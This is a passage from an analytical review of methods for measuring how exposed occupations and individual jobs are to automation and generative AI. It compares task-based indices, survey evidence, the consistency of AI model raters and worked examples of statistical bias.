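Measuring individual jobs removes 50 workers from the count in A and adds 50 in B, so the total stays at 100. If B had 300 workers, the total would rise from 100 to 200. If B had 20, it would fall from 100 to 60. The change in the total depends on how many people work in occupations just above and just below the cut-off, and on how much jobs differ within each occupation.

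The size of the fall also limits what such differences can explain. For the US figure to drop from 38 to 9 percent, at least 29 of every 38 jobs in high-risk occupations, or 76 percent, had to end up at or below 0.7. Even if all of these jobs scored exactly 0.7 and all the others scored 1, the average for the high-risk occupations would be

0.76 × 0.7 + 0.24 × 1 = 0.77

With occupational averages unchanged, differences between jobs in the same occupation could therefore explain the whole fall only if the high-risk occupations averaged 0.77 or less, barely above the 0.7 cut-off. An occupation averaging 0.9, for example, could have at most a third of its jobs at or below 0.7. The averages of the high-risk occupations probably fell as well.

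The averages may have fallen because the workers' answers revealed difficult tasks that the official descriptions leave out, in which case the lower averages are more accurate. Or they may have fallen because of statistical shrinkage, the tendency of predictions from imperfect data to lie closer to the overall average than the true values do.

Suppose that half of all jobs have a probability of 0.9 and half have a probability of 0.1. Workers' answers about their tasks place a job in the correct half 70 percent of the time. The best prediction for a job that looks automatable is then

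0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

For a job that doesn't look automatable, the probability is 0.34. The jobs haven't changed and the average is still 0.5, but the share above 0.7 has fallen from 50 percent to zero. Frey and Osborne's probabilities are particularly prone to this effect because about 80 percent of employment is either above 0.7 or below 0.3. Survey answers describe jobs imperfectly, so some shrinkage is almost unavoidable. The headline figures are not enough to determine how much of the 29-point fall is due to shrinkage.

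The cut-off makes the effect look larger, since a small drop in a job's estimated risk can take it out of the high-risk group. In the OECD's results, lowering the cut-off from 70 to 50 percent would raise the share of jobs above it from 14 to 46 percent. That is close to Frey and Osborne's 47 percent, though their figure covers only the United States and uses the 70 percent cut-off.

Frey and Osborne responded to the lower estimates in 2018, and Frey repeated his objection to the OECD's work in an interview with the New Statesman (2020). He argued that the OECD had not published enough data to prove that variation within occupations explains the gap. He said that its researchers "don't show a single plot or figure" on this, although it is their paper's key argument.

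A plot of the predictions within a few high-risk occupations would help to separate the two explanations, real differences between workers and shrinkage. Real differences would be the better explanation if the predictions for telemarketers ranged from 0.3 to 0.95 depending on the tasks they reported, and shrinkage would be if nearly all of them were close to 0.6. Arntz and colleagues partly answer Frey, since they compared both approaches with other things equal, which a comparison of separate studies can't do. But their comparison shows only that changing the level of analysis lowered the figure, and doesn't establish the reason.

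Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could do every task in an occupation's official description, then counted everyone in the occupation. The critics are right on the main point, that this is a poor way to count automatable jobs. The 47 percent estimate is probably too high even if all of Frey and Osborne's labels are correct. The 9 percent estimate may well be too low, because shrinkage moves jobs out of the high-risk group whether or not they are automatable. Das Progressive Zentrum cites a German survey in which 13 percent of workers expected a machine to do their job within ten years, close to the estimate of 12 percent for Germany. The survey is weak support for that estimate, since most workers are not experts on what machines can do.

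All of these figures concern earlier technology. Frey and Osborne wrote in 2013 about machine learning, driverless cars and robots, when chatbots could not convince judges that they were human. They thought machines were unlikely to take over work requiring a high degree of creative or social intelligence in the following decades. They also asked about full automation, not whether AI could speed up part of the work. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) found a rank correlation of −0.58 between Frey and Osborne's probabilities and its own British measure of exposure to generative AI, meaning that occupations with a higher probability of automation tended to be less exposed to generative AI. The 47 and 9 percent figures help show how the level of measurement affects a result, but neither estimates current exposure.

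### What workers report about their tasks

Surveys of tasks provide more direct evidence of differences within occupations, because they do not depend on anyone's judgment about automation. Autor and Handel (2013), in *Putting Tasks to the Test*, analyzed a survey of US workers that included questions about their own jobs. Their main sample had 1,333 workers in 241 occupations. They combined the answers into three scales:

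- abstract tasks, from the length of documents read, the use of mathematics, problems that take at least 30 minutes to solve, and time spent supervising others
- routine tasks, from time spent on short, repetitive tasks and a lack of face-to-face contact with customers, suppliers or students
- manual tasks, from time spent on physical work

Occupation alone accounted for 53 percent of the variation between workers in abstract tasks, 48 percent in routine tasks and 62 percent in manual tasks. Adding education, experience, language, sex and race raised these figures slightly, to between 49 and 65 percent. Occupation was the best predictor of what people did at work, but a third to a half of the variation remained unexplained even with all these factors included.

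That remainder only roughly measures how much jobs differ. Some of it is error, since two people with identical jobs may describe them differently. On the other hand, with only five or six workers per occupation, the 241 occupations would account for about 18 percent of the variation even if workers had been assigned to them at random. The true share that occupation explains is therefore lower than the raw figures suggest.

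Autor and Handel used pay to check whether the differences were real. Industrial psychologists tend to treat all variation within an occupation as measurement error. Pure error should be unrelated to wages, but among workers in the same occupation, those who scored one standard deviation higher on abstract tasks earned about 7 percent more, and those who scored one standard deviation higher on manual tasks earned about 14 percent less. Both relationships remained after Autor and Handel controlled for education, experience and demographic characteristics, although the pay gap for manual tasks shrank to about 10 percent. Routine tasks had no clear relationship with pay within occupations.

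Another explanation for the link between workers' answers and their pay is that some unmeasured trait, such as confidence, affects both pay and how people describe their work. Autor and Handel doubt that this is the main reason but could not rule it out. Workers' own answers helped to predict wages even when the comparisons included the average answers for the occupation and similar measures from O\*NET. Replacing individual answers with occupational averages would therefore lose information related to pay.

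Some of the differences are related to language and gender. Workers who took the survey in Spanish scored about 0.6 standard deviations lower on abstract tasks than English speakers in the same occupation with similar education and experience. Women did somewhat more routine work than comparable men in the same occupation. An exposure score for the whole occupation would not show either difference, although their exact size is uncertain because the sample was small.

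The survey shows that tasks vary within occupations, but it predates generative AI and does not measure how much AI exposure varies. For example, a worker who reads long documents and one who supervises a team can have the same score for abstract tasks, but current AI would probably help them to different degrees.

### What employers report

Employers also describe differences within occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics runs the Occupational Requirements Survey to help the Social Security Administration decide disability claims. Interviewers choose jobs at a workplace, each of which can cover several workers, and ask the employer what tasks each job requires. Because the question is open-ended, the answers can include tasks that O\*NET doesn't list for the occupation, though employers may also forget some tasks.

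In *What Makes Work from Home Work* (2025), Nestoriak and Oh turned these answers into comparable data. They used a language model to match 555,081 combinations of occupation and task with the O\*NET tasks closest in meaning, then grouped the tasks into 37 general work activities. They checked 230 matches by hand and found about 84 percent acceptable. Only 40 percent of the matches were to a task that O\*NET lists for the same occupation. Some of the others are errors, but many probably reflect work that occupations have in common.

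Nestoriak and Oh examined which tasks are associated with permission to work from home. Even among software developers, only 65 percent of jobs allowed it, and the share was 24 percent among customer service representatives. Customer service jobs that involved communicating with colleagues were 13 percentage points less likely to allow remote work than those that did not. Among software developers, the difference was about 22 points for communicating with colleagues and 36 points for training others. These results fit earlier studies of individual companies, which found that working apart made it harder to consult or mentor colleagues.

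The pattern is much weaker across the whole economy. For each activity, the table shows how many percentage points more or less likely a job is to allow remote work if it includes that activity.

| Work activity | Across all jobs | Within the same occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing data or information | +8.7 | −0.5 |
| Interacting with computers | +8.0 | −0.3 |
| Assisting and caring for others | −6.8 | −1.4 |
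| Performing administrative activities | −3.3 | −2.7 |

Jobs that involve computers are more likely to allow remote work, but almost entirely because they belong to occupations where remote work is common. Within an occupation, only a few activities are still clearly related to remote work. Nestoriak and Oh suggest that comparing jobs within so many occupations leaves too little variation to detect an effect. That explanation seems incomplete, because the margins of error are about as small within occupations as across them. With 102,000 jobs in the data, the within-occupation estimates are close to zero, not just imprecise.

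Errors in matching may be part of the reason. The model used occupation titles as well as task descriptions, which makes it more likely to match jobs with the same title to the same O\*NET tasks, even when the employers described different work. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that differences within occupations always matter, since they can range from negligible to large depending on the question and the occupation. Nobody has yet used these data to show how AI exposure varies within an occupation, although the matched tasks would make that possible.

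### A British index for individual jobs

Henseke and colleagues built an exposure index that varies between workers in the same occupation. It combines ratings by AI models with the British Skills and Employment Surveys, in which workers say how important each of up to 44 activities is in their job. The activities include writing long documents, solving problems, selling and using physical strength. The surveys have complete answers from 3,304 workers in 2017 and 5,784 in 2023 and 2024.

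Selling involves different work at a software company than at a builder, so the researchers had the models rate each of the 44 activities separately for 25 broad occupation groups, giving 1,100 combinations. The models used the rubric by Eloundou and colleagues with two changes. A task counts as exposed if AI could save a quarter of the time, instead of half. And because an activity such as problem solving covers many kinds of work, the model divides it between the four exposure classes instead of choosing one. For example, it could rate the activity 40 percent unexposed, 40 percent directly exposed and 20 percent tool-dependent. Tool-dependent work gets the usual half credit, so the score would be 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

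If *s*<sub>ok</sub> is the score of activity *k* in occupation group *o*, and *I*<sub>ki</sub> is the importance that worker *i* gives the activity, from 0 for irrelevant to 1 for essential, the worker's exposure is

*G*<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> (*I*<sub>ki</sub> · *s*<sub>ok</sub>) / Σ<sub>k</sub> *I*<sub>ki</sub>

Imagine two paralegals whose work consists of writing, with a score of 0.6, and dealing with clients, with a score of 0.2. The first gives writing an importance of 1 and clients 0.5, and the second does the reverse. Their scores are

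(1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) / 1.5 = 0.47

(0.5 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2) / 1.5 = 0.33

An O\*NET score could not distinguish between workers who share an occupation. The index can, but it captures only differences in which activities matter to each worker. It assumes that AI helps equally with writing for everyone in the same broad group, whether they write standard letters or original legal arguments. The weights also measure how important each activity is rather than how much time it takes, and the 44 activities cover only about a third of working hours.

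Exposure is highest in professional and office work. Managers, professionals and technicians average the 69th percentile of all workers, while machine operatives, elementary workers and customer service staff average the 14th. Graduates are about 25 percentile points above people whose highest qualification is from secondary school. But among workers in the same detailed occupation, that gap shrinks to 2.7 points, and differences by age and ethnicity are no longer distinguishable from zero. An occupation score would therefore capture most of the differences in average exposure between such groups, even though it would misplace many individuals.

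Changes over time also occurred almost entirely between occupations. Average exposure rose by 4.5 percentile points between 2017 and 2023/24, and 99.6 percent of the rise came from people moving into more exposed occupations. Autor, Levy and Murnane found much larger changes within occupations during the spread of computers. The two results may be compatible, because the British data end in early 2024, when few jobs had been reorganized around generative AI. The data may also miss some changes within occupations, since a paralegal who now reviews contracts with AI may still call reading them essential.

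Henseke and colleagues also applied their method to PIAAC, the survey that Arntz and colleagues used. They sorted 84,560 workers in 22 countries into groups by occupation and industry. These groups accounted for 70 percent of the variation in exposure that remained after controls for country, sex, age, education and skills. The other 30 percent was between workers in the same group. Some of that 30 percent reflects differences between detailed occupations, because the groups are broad. The method also makes exposure scores within each group more similar, because members share the same AI ratings. The 30 percent is therefore only a rough guide to how much exposure varies within an occupation.

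### When the AI raters disagree

Nine models (five from OpenAI, three from Google, and GLM 5.2) rated all 1,100 combinations. Their rankings of jobs by exposure were fairly similar, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92, but their scores differed widely. The share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent, depending only on the model.

Raising the threshold for time savings from 25 to 50 percent had a similar effect. The share of jobs above 0.5 fell from 29 to 4 percent, but the order of the jobs hardly changed.

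The researchers then measured how consistently the ratings rank the 1,100 combinations when one part of the process changes. A value of 1 would mean perfect consistency.

| What changes | Consistency of a single rating |
|---|---|
| Random variation, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.962 |
| Random variation, GPT-4o | 0.891 |
| Wording of the prompt | 0.845 |
| Model version, OpenAI | 0.841 |
| Company | 0.756 |
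| Model version, Google | 0.745 |

Asking the same model again is therefore a weak test of reliability. Replacing one Google model with another changed the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model. Averaging all nine models raised consistency from 0.75 to 0.96, so the average ranking is much more dependable than any single model's.

Because the score levels are unstable, Henseke and colleagues use each worker's percentile rank instead. They repeat every analysis nine times, once with each model's ratings, and report the range of results along with a combined estimate. The margin of error for the combined estimate includes both disagreement between models and sampling error.

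The disagreement matters for some questions but not others. The Labour Force Survey does not record tasks, so to study pay the researchers had to assign each worker the average exposure of their occupation. Relative to 2022, pay from 2023 to early 2026 was about 2 percent lower in more exposed occupations than in occupations one interquartile range less exposed. The estimates were between 1.8 and 2.2 percent for all nine models. The decline started before ChatGPT, so AI may not be the cause. After the researchers accounted for remote work, job advertisements had a positive relationship with exposure for seven models and a slightly negative one for two, so a study with a single rater could have reported either.

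Using nine models does not remove errors that they all share, which could arise if they learned from the same articles about which jobs AI will affect. The index has a correlation of 0.76 with the human ratings by Eloundou and colleagues and 0.75 with their GPT-4 ratings. If it mainly reflected a bias peculiar to language models, it should agree more closely with GPT-4. The comparison can't rule out a bias that the models share with people.

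## Errors that come with finer task data

Scoring an occupation by its tasks replaces one judgment with about 20. It requires a complete list of tasks and a rater who applies the same standard to all of them. If the list leaves out part of the work, or the rater consistently scores exposure too high, the extra detail makes the result look more accurate than it is.

### Tasks missing from the lists

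In *TaskNet*, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) used an automated interview system to ask 132 workers in six occupations what they do at work. The interviews produced 2,726 task reports, about 21 per worker, which the researchers condensed into 202 statements. Another 318 workers in the same occupations then gave 7,923 ratings of how relevant and important these tasks were. Analysts at the O\*NET Center accepted the statements, but Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* that this doesn't mean O\*NET has added them to its public database.

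EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) reports that 79 of the 202 statements had no counterpart in O\*NET and 58 refined an existing description. The researchers also checked both lists against job postings and reports from workers whose interviews had not contributed to TaskNet.

| | TaskNet | O\*NET 31.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Entries for the six occupations | 202 | 118 |
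| Coverage of tasks reported by other workers | 89% | 79% |
| Coverage of activities in job postings | 72.5% | 70.2% |

The 79 new statements make up 39 percent of TaskNet's list, but O\*NET covered 79 percent of the tasks the other workers reported, so the tasks it lacks probably come up less often than those it lists. TaskNet's advantage shrinks from 10 percentage points to about 2 on job postings. The postings seem to be the harder test because employers wrote them for another purpose, while the other workers' reports presumably came from the same kind of interview as those behind TaskNet. A list with 202 entries also has more chances to match a reported task than one with 118.

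Interviews also miss tasks. TaskNet matched only 75 percent of the O\*NET entries, leaving about 30 entries unmatched. Workers may no longer do some of these tasks, but they may not have mentioned others. With about 22 interviews per occupation, a rare duty could easily be missed.

Some of the changes come from AI itself. In a research post reported by EconoTimes, Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI systems, says AI adoption created or reshaped five tasks. They include designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-generated legal material. Task lists from before 2023 are unlikely to include work such as a paralegal checking AI-written citations.

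When Wang and colleagues estimated exposure with the new lists, some estimates rose and others fell. The direction depends on how exposed the missing tasks are. Suppose the listed tasks have an average score *S*, and the missing tasks take up a share *q* of working time and have an average score *m*. The correct score is then

(1 − *q*) · *S* + *q* · *m*

and the list's error is *q* · (*S* − *m*). If *S* is 0.5 and the missing tasks take 21 percent of the time, the correct score could be anywhere from 0.395, if AI helps with none of them, to 0.605, if all are directly exposed. If the missing tasks score 0.5 on average, leaving them out doesn't change the result at all. The 21 percent is the share of reported tasks that O\*NET didn't cover. It may be a poor estimate of their share of time, since a report of a task doesn't indicate how long the task takes.

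Six occupations are too few to show how large the gap is across the other 900 or so. Nordqvist also notes that AI helped process the interviews, so errors in summarizing or merging reports could affect the comparison.

### Old lists and borrowed lists

Each statement in O\*NET's task file has its own date, number of respondents and source type. The documentation's example is a statement that human factors engineers collect data by observing work or witnessing tests. It is dated August 2024 and lists 20 respondents, with occupational experts as the source. One release can therefore contain statements of different ages, and researchers can't tell from the release date how recently anyone checked a particular task list.

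In *Extracting ONET Features from the NLx Corpus*, Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) describe O\*NET's data as infrequently updated and based on small survey samples. They extract the same kinds of information from job postings, which employers rewrite more often. The number of task statements in O\*NET rose by only 42 between releases 30.2 and 31.0. That figure is additions minus deletions, so the number of revised statements may be larger.

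Old task lists cause errors when occupations change quickly. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) found that changes within occupations accounted for most of the change in what US workers do. A researcher who rates an old list with a new model therefore measures what current AI could do in a job as it used to be.

Using American task data for workers in another country requires assumptions about which tasks they do, how long they spend on each and what equipment they have. An occupation average can still be right if some of these assumptions are wrong, but more detailed estimates require the American data to match local work more closely. Suppose paralegals elsewhere do more drafting and less research than American ones, and the two tasks are equally exposed. The occupation average would still be correct, but an estimate of how many hours of drafting AI could save would be too low.

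Lund and colleagues argue that the limits of a 2023 AI model and an American task list compound each other when researchers apply the exposure scores to other countries. Suppose, for example, that AI has learned to operate office software since 2023, raising the exposure of software tasks from 0 to 1, while all other tasks still score 0.5. Software tasks take 20 percent of working time in the United States and 60 percent in the country under study.

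| | American task mix | Local task mix |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 ratings | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Current ratings | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The correct score for local workers today is 0.8, but a researcher using a borrowed task mix and old ratings gets 0.4. Replacing only the task mix lowers the score to 0.2, further from the correct value, because the local mix gives more weight to tasks with outdated ratings. A country that pays for its own task survey but keeps the 2023 ratings could therefore make its index less accurate.

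### Ratings that depend on the rater

Even with a perfect task list, different raters produce different scores. In the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues, people and GPT-4 agreed on the average level of direct exposure, but people rated an average of 32 percent of an occupation's tasks as tool-dependent, while GPT-4 rated 41 percent that way. They may also have chosen different tasks as directly exposed, despite the equal averages.

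Newer models also differ in how much exposure they assign. When Mouchel and colleagues gave seven models the same 2026 rubric and the same evidence, the models' mean task scores ranged from 0.205 to 0.369. All seven gave less credit than GPT-4 for software that doesn't exist yet, putting 12 to 24 percent of tasks in the classes that require additional software or vision, compared with 41.4 percent in GPT-4's ratings. But six of the seven labeled more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had.

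The comparison with GPT-4 doesn't isolate the effect of a newer model, because the rubric changed too. Comparisons of individual occupations have the same problem. Paralegals score 0.53 in GPT-4's ratings and 0.86 in the version of the new index that Mouchel and colleagues adjusted to match observed use of Claude, but the two scores differ in rubric, models, evidence and method of combination. The spread among the seven models is better evidence of rater disagreement, because they all answered the same questions.

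Rankings usually look much more stable than levels, but part of that stability comes from the easy distinction between physical work and desk work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* used three 2026 models (Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3) to rate the same 17,951 occupation-task pairs. Each model's scores had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.92 with the β scores of Eloundou and colleagues. Among the tasks that remained after the study screened out physical work, the correlation fell to between 0.38 and 0.43. Finer analysis depends on distinguishing between kinds of desk work, where the agreement is much weaker.

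Rater error explains only part of that fall. The study rates how well AI could learn a task by trial and reward, which differs from whether AI could halve the time the task takes. Correlations also tend to fall when tasks are more alike.

*Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) shows a similar difference between coarse and fine distinctions. It estimates exposure both from a rubric and from simulations, and tests how well the importance of basic skills, such as writing and reading comprehension, predicts each estimate. For tasks with at least moderate exposure, skills explained 72 percent of the variation in the simulation-based measure and 74 percent in the rubric-based one. For highly exposed tasks, the two methods diverged, and high exposure in the simulations was spread over occupations with many different skills. Either method could show which occupations AI affects at all,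 but a list of the most exposed occupations would depend on the method used.

### Giving the raters evidence

A language model that sees only a task description has to rely on what it learned in training about the task and about AI. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, argue that policymakers should not accept scores produced this way. They showed that the labels are fragile by raising only the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, from 0 to 1. This changed the label of more than 20 percent of occupation-task pairs.

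Their alternative is to search more than 34,000 news articles and about 19,000 research abstracts for passages relevant to each task. The model receives these passages and information about working conditions, such as how much face-to-face contact the occupation involves, and has to explain its label. They also want researchers to repeat the ratings regularly, since evidence about AI goes out of date.

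With this method, the same change in temperature altered fewer than 1.6 percent of labels. When the labels with and without evidence differed, both human and AI judges preferred the evidence-based one in over 72 percent of cases. The correlation between occupation scores and observed use of Claude also rose for all three models, by 3.5 to 9.2 percent.

The improvement in consistency is impressive, but a model that reads the same misleading article every time will also give consistent answers. The judges' preferences are also hard to interpret, because both AI judges saw the explanations as well as the labels, and an explanation that cites published evidence may look convincing even when the label is wrong. In their November paper, Mouchel and colleagues do not treat their own pairwise comparisons from the development stage as evidence, because they had curated the task sets.

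In the November paper, adding the articles, the working conditions and an instruction to split each task into parts lowered the average task score from 0.465 to 0.311. The scores' ability to separate physical from nonphysical tasks fell slightly, from 0.915 to 0.885, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the correlation with Claude use by occupation rose from 0.60 to 0.66. Because all three additions were made together, nobody can tell how much of any change was due to the articles.

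Mouchel and colleagues also acknowledge that news articles may be promotional and may cover some occupations much better than others. Their search found at least one passage for 99.6 percent of tasks, but many of these passages probably concern related work or AI in general, since direct tests of AI on particular tasks are scarce. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 29 benchmarks that cover 924 of 18,797 O\*NET tasks, or about 5 percent. This is the company's own count, and it understates how much testing there has been because it leaves out benchmarks that AI systems have already mastered.

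Using records of AI use to set the level can also introduce errors. Mouchel and colleagues weighted the seven models so that their combined score came as close as possible to observed use of Claude. Because 92 percent of the tasks had no recorded use, Qwen3, the model that gave the lowest scores, received 51 percent of the weight. But a task may have no recorded use either because AI can't help with it or because the people who do it use another service. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, find that measures based on chat records also tend to assign too many conversations to generic activities.

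Requiring evidence that others can inspect is still sensible. A reader who disagrees with a score can then look up the passages behind it, which is impossible when the score rests only on a model's training. The evidence so far doesn't settle how high the scores should be.

### When averaging removes errors

Averaging reduces some of these errors and leaves others untouched. Suppose that a rater's score for each task differs from the correct score in two ways. One is an independent error, which is positive for some tasks and negative for others, with a standard deviation of σ. The other is a bias *b*, the same for every task, because the rater is too generous or too strict. If an occupation has *n* equally weighted tasks, the typical error in its average score is

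√(*b*<sup>2</sup> + σ<sup>2</sup>/*n*)

The table uses an independent error of 0.3, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Number of tasks | Error without bias | Error with a bias of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Averaging the ratings of 20 tasks removes more than three quarters of the error if the ratings are unbiased. Rating the whole occupation once lacks this advantage, because there are no other ratings to offset a bad guess. If the task ratings are biased, the error never falls below 0.1, however many tasks the list contains.

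This kind of bias must account for almost all of the difference between the seven models' means. An independent error of 0.3 in each task's rating would shift a model's mean over 10,000 tasks by only about 0.3/√10,000 = 0.003. The gap between the lowest and highest means was 0.164, and rating more tasks would not narrow it.

Averaging across tasks reduces error less when the weights are unequal. If one of 20 tasks takes half of the working time and the others share the rest equally, an independent error of 0.3 per task leaves an error of about 0.15 in the occupation score, roughly the same as with four equally weighted tasks. Time shares are still the right weights for estimating affected working time, but they give a mistake about the main task a large effect on the occupation score.

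A bias that is the same for all tasks cancels out when researchers compare occupations. If two occupations' scores are both 0.1 too high, the difference between them is still correct, although the number of occupations above a cut-off of 0.5 may be too high. But a rater's bias may depend on the type of task. Suppose a model overrates writing tasks by 0.2 and rates everything else correctly. An occupation whose workers spend 80 percent of their time writing then scores 0.16 too high, and one whose workers spend 10 percent scores 0.02 too high. The first could rank above the second only because of the rater's bias, and neither a longer task list nor a larger sample of workers would correct the error.

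Independent errors don't cancel out in every statistic. Concentration, the variance of exposure across an occupation's tasks, goes up when ratings are noisy. If all 20 tasks in an occupation are equally exposed, the correct concentration is zero, but independent errors of 0.3 produce an expected value of

0.3<sup>2</sup> × (1 − 1/20) = 0.086

Adding tasks doesn't help, because the value approaches 0.09 as the list grows. A researcher could easily mistake this noise for evidence that AI affects some of an occupation's tasks and not others. Claims about a single task don't benefit from averaging over tasks.

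Averaging several raters' scores reduces biases peculiar to individual raters. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) uses the mean of eight models' scores for each task, because any single model can be systematically harsher or more generous than others. The British index uses nine raters for the same reason. Averaging helps most when the raters' biases are unrelated, but AI models often have common origins. Three of the seven models that Mouchel and colleagues used share a lineage with Alibaba's Qwen models, so they may provide the equivalent of fewer than three independent ratings. If every model overrates legal drafting by 0.1, the average will also be 0.1 too high, no matter how many models are included.

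## How the choice of measure changes which jobs count as exposed

Measures of exposure to generative AI often disagree about particular jobs. Differences in their level of detail may be one reason, but most measures also differ in who rated the work, what AI system the raters imagined and how the researchers turned scores into categories. Some of the largest disagreements are between indices that score exactly the same tasks.

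### Averages and spread in the ILO index

The International Labour Organization (ILO) built its index on ISCO tasks so that the index could cover countries without their own task data. Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2025) describe the first version, from 2023, in *Generative AI and Jobs*. They had GPT-4 score the official tasks for each ISCO occupation. Because the official lists vary from 4 to 14 tasks, they also had GPT-4 write ten tasks for every occupation and compared the results. This took about 25,000 requests to the model. They then combined the scores with the ILO's employment data, which cover four-digit occupations in about 73 countries.

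The index uses both the average and the spread of an occupation's task scores. A high average with little spread suggests that AI could automate most of the work. A low average with a large spread suggests that AI could take over a few tasks and assist, or "augment", a worker who still does the rest. The four occupations below are invented, and each has four tasks.

| Occupation | Task scores | Average | Standard deviation |
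|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

A and B would look alike on a plain average, although B has a task that AI can barely help with, and so would C and D. In the ILO's scheme, A is a candidate for automation and C for augmentation, while B and D are neither. A plain average would therefore place occupations differently from the ILO's scheme when they combine very exposed tasks with unexposed ones.

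Clerical work is the only broad group that Gmyrek and colleagues found to be highly exposed. The table shows their estimates of employment in each category.

| Potential effect | Low-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | 0.4% | 5.5% |
| Augmentation | 10.4% | 13.4% |

The share of jobs exposed to automation is almost fourteen times as high in rich countries as in poor ones, but the share open to augmentation is only about 1.3 times as high. Adding the two categories together gives 18.9 percent for rich countries and 10.8 percent for poor ones, which hides most of the difference in automation. The categories also matter for comparisons by sex. In high-income countries, 8.5 percent of women and 3.9 percent of men are in highly exposed jobs, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

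The ILO revised the index in 2025 using Polish task data, surveys of workers and expert reviews, and now sorts exposed occupations into four levels. Párraga Pérez (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure*, reports that about 25 percent of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure, but only 3.3 percent are in the most exposed level. Both figures are well below the IMF's 40 percent, which counts everyone in an occupation with above-median exposure. The three figures are compatible because each uses a different definition of who counts as exposed.

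Studies that reuse the ILO's task scores don't always keep the spread of scores within each occupation. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) starts with 3,265 task scores for 427 occupations and averages them within each occupation. Because its employment data cover only 40 broader groups, it then averages the occupations in each group, giving rare and common occupations equal weight. The final scores are based on individual tasks, but they can't distinguish a group whose tasks all have middling scores from one with a mix of high and low scores.

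The spread of an occupation's task scores is harder to measure than their average, because random rating errors inflate the spread and the 2025 scores are based on fewer than eight tasks per occupation. Such errors could move an occupation from the automation category to the augmentation category even if its average is right.

### Four versions of one task index

The 2026 index by Mouchel and colleagues shows how much a result can change even when the tasks stay the same. Seven models rated every task twice, once with evidence (the articles, the working conditions and the instruction to split tasks into parts) and once without. The researchers then combined the ratings using either equal weights or the weights calibrated to Claude use.

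This gives four versions of the index. The table shows how many US workers each version places in occupations with a score above 0.5.

| | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 69.0 million (52.8%) | 39.0 million (29.9%) |
| Calibrated weights | 49.9 million (38.2%) | 30.1 million (23.0%) |

All four versions use the same tasks, rubric, models and time shares, but the highest count of exposed workers is more than twice the lowest. GPT-4's ratings from 2023, which Mouchel and colleagues use as their benchmark, give a count of 36.2 million. The new index's count can be higher or lower than that, depending on the version.

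Evidence has the larger effect on the count. In the calibrated versions, adding it moves 136 occupations, with 19.8 million workers, below 0.5 and none above it.

The comparison with the benchmark also depends on how much credit tool-dependent tasks receive. Mouchel and colleagues recalculated the counts for five settings. Both versions of their index in the table include evidence.

| Credit for tool-dependent tasks | 2023 benchmark | Equal weights | Calibrated |
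|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

When tool-dependent tasks get the usual half credit, the calibrated index counts about 6 million fewer exposed workers than the benchmark. When they get no credit, it counts about 3 million more. The order reverses because the newer models label fewer tasks as tool-dependent but generally label more as directly exposed. The benchmark would therefore seem too low to someone who wants to know what workers can do with today's chatbots, and too high to someone who also counts software that companies might build later.

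One index can have lower average exposure than another but more workers above the cut-off for being exposed. With a credit of 0.25, the average worker's exposure is 0.214 in the calibrated index and 0.249 in the benchmark, but the calibrated index has 6.3 million more workers above the 0.5 cut-off. Its exposure must be more concentrated in certain occupations, which pass the cut-off while many others score very low.

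### Why court reporters fall and paralegals rise

The changes for particular occupations are much larger than the change in the total.

| Occupation | 2023 benchmark | Calibrated index |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General pediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |

Mouchel and colleagues attribute the largest falls in exposure to physical work and live interaction. They instructed the models to label a task by the part that takes most of the worker's time. Flight attendants' announcements of delays were rated as directly exposed in the benchmark, presumably because a language model can write the announcement, but are unexposed in the new index because somebody still has to speak to the passengers. Similarly, a court reporter has to attend the whole hearing, which AI doesn't shorten.

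This reasoning is more convincing for pediatricians than for court reporters. A court that accepted transcripts produced by speech recognition might not need a reporter in the room. AI would then have taken over the work without halving the time it takes, and a rubric based only on time savings could easily fail to capture this. The fall from 0.96 to 0.21 is therefore not reassuring for anyone considering training as a court reporter.

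Paralegals probably moved the other way because so much of their work involves documents, and under the 2026 rubric, web searches and long files no longer count as requiring additional software. When a task moves from tool-dependent to directly exposed, its score rises from 0.5 to 1.

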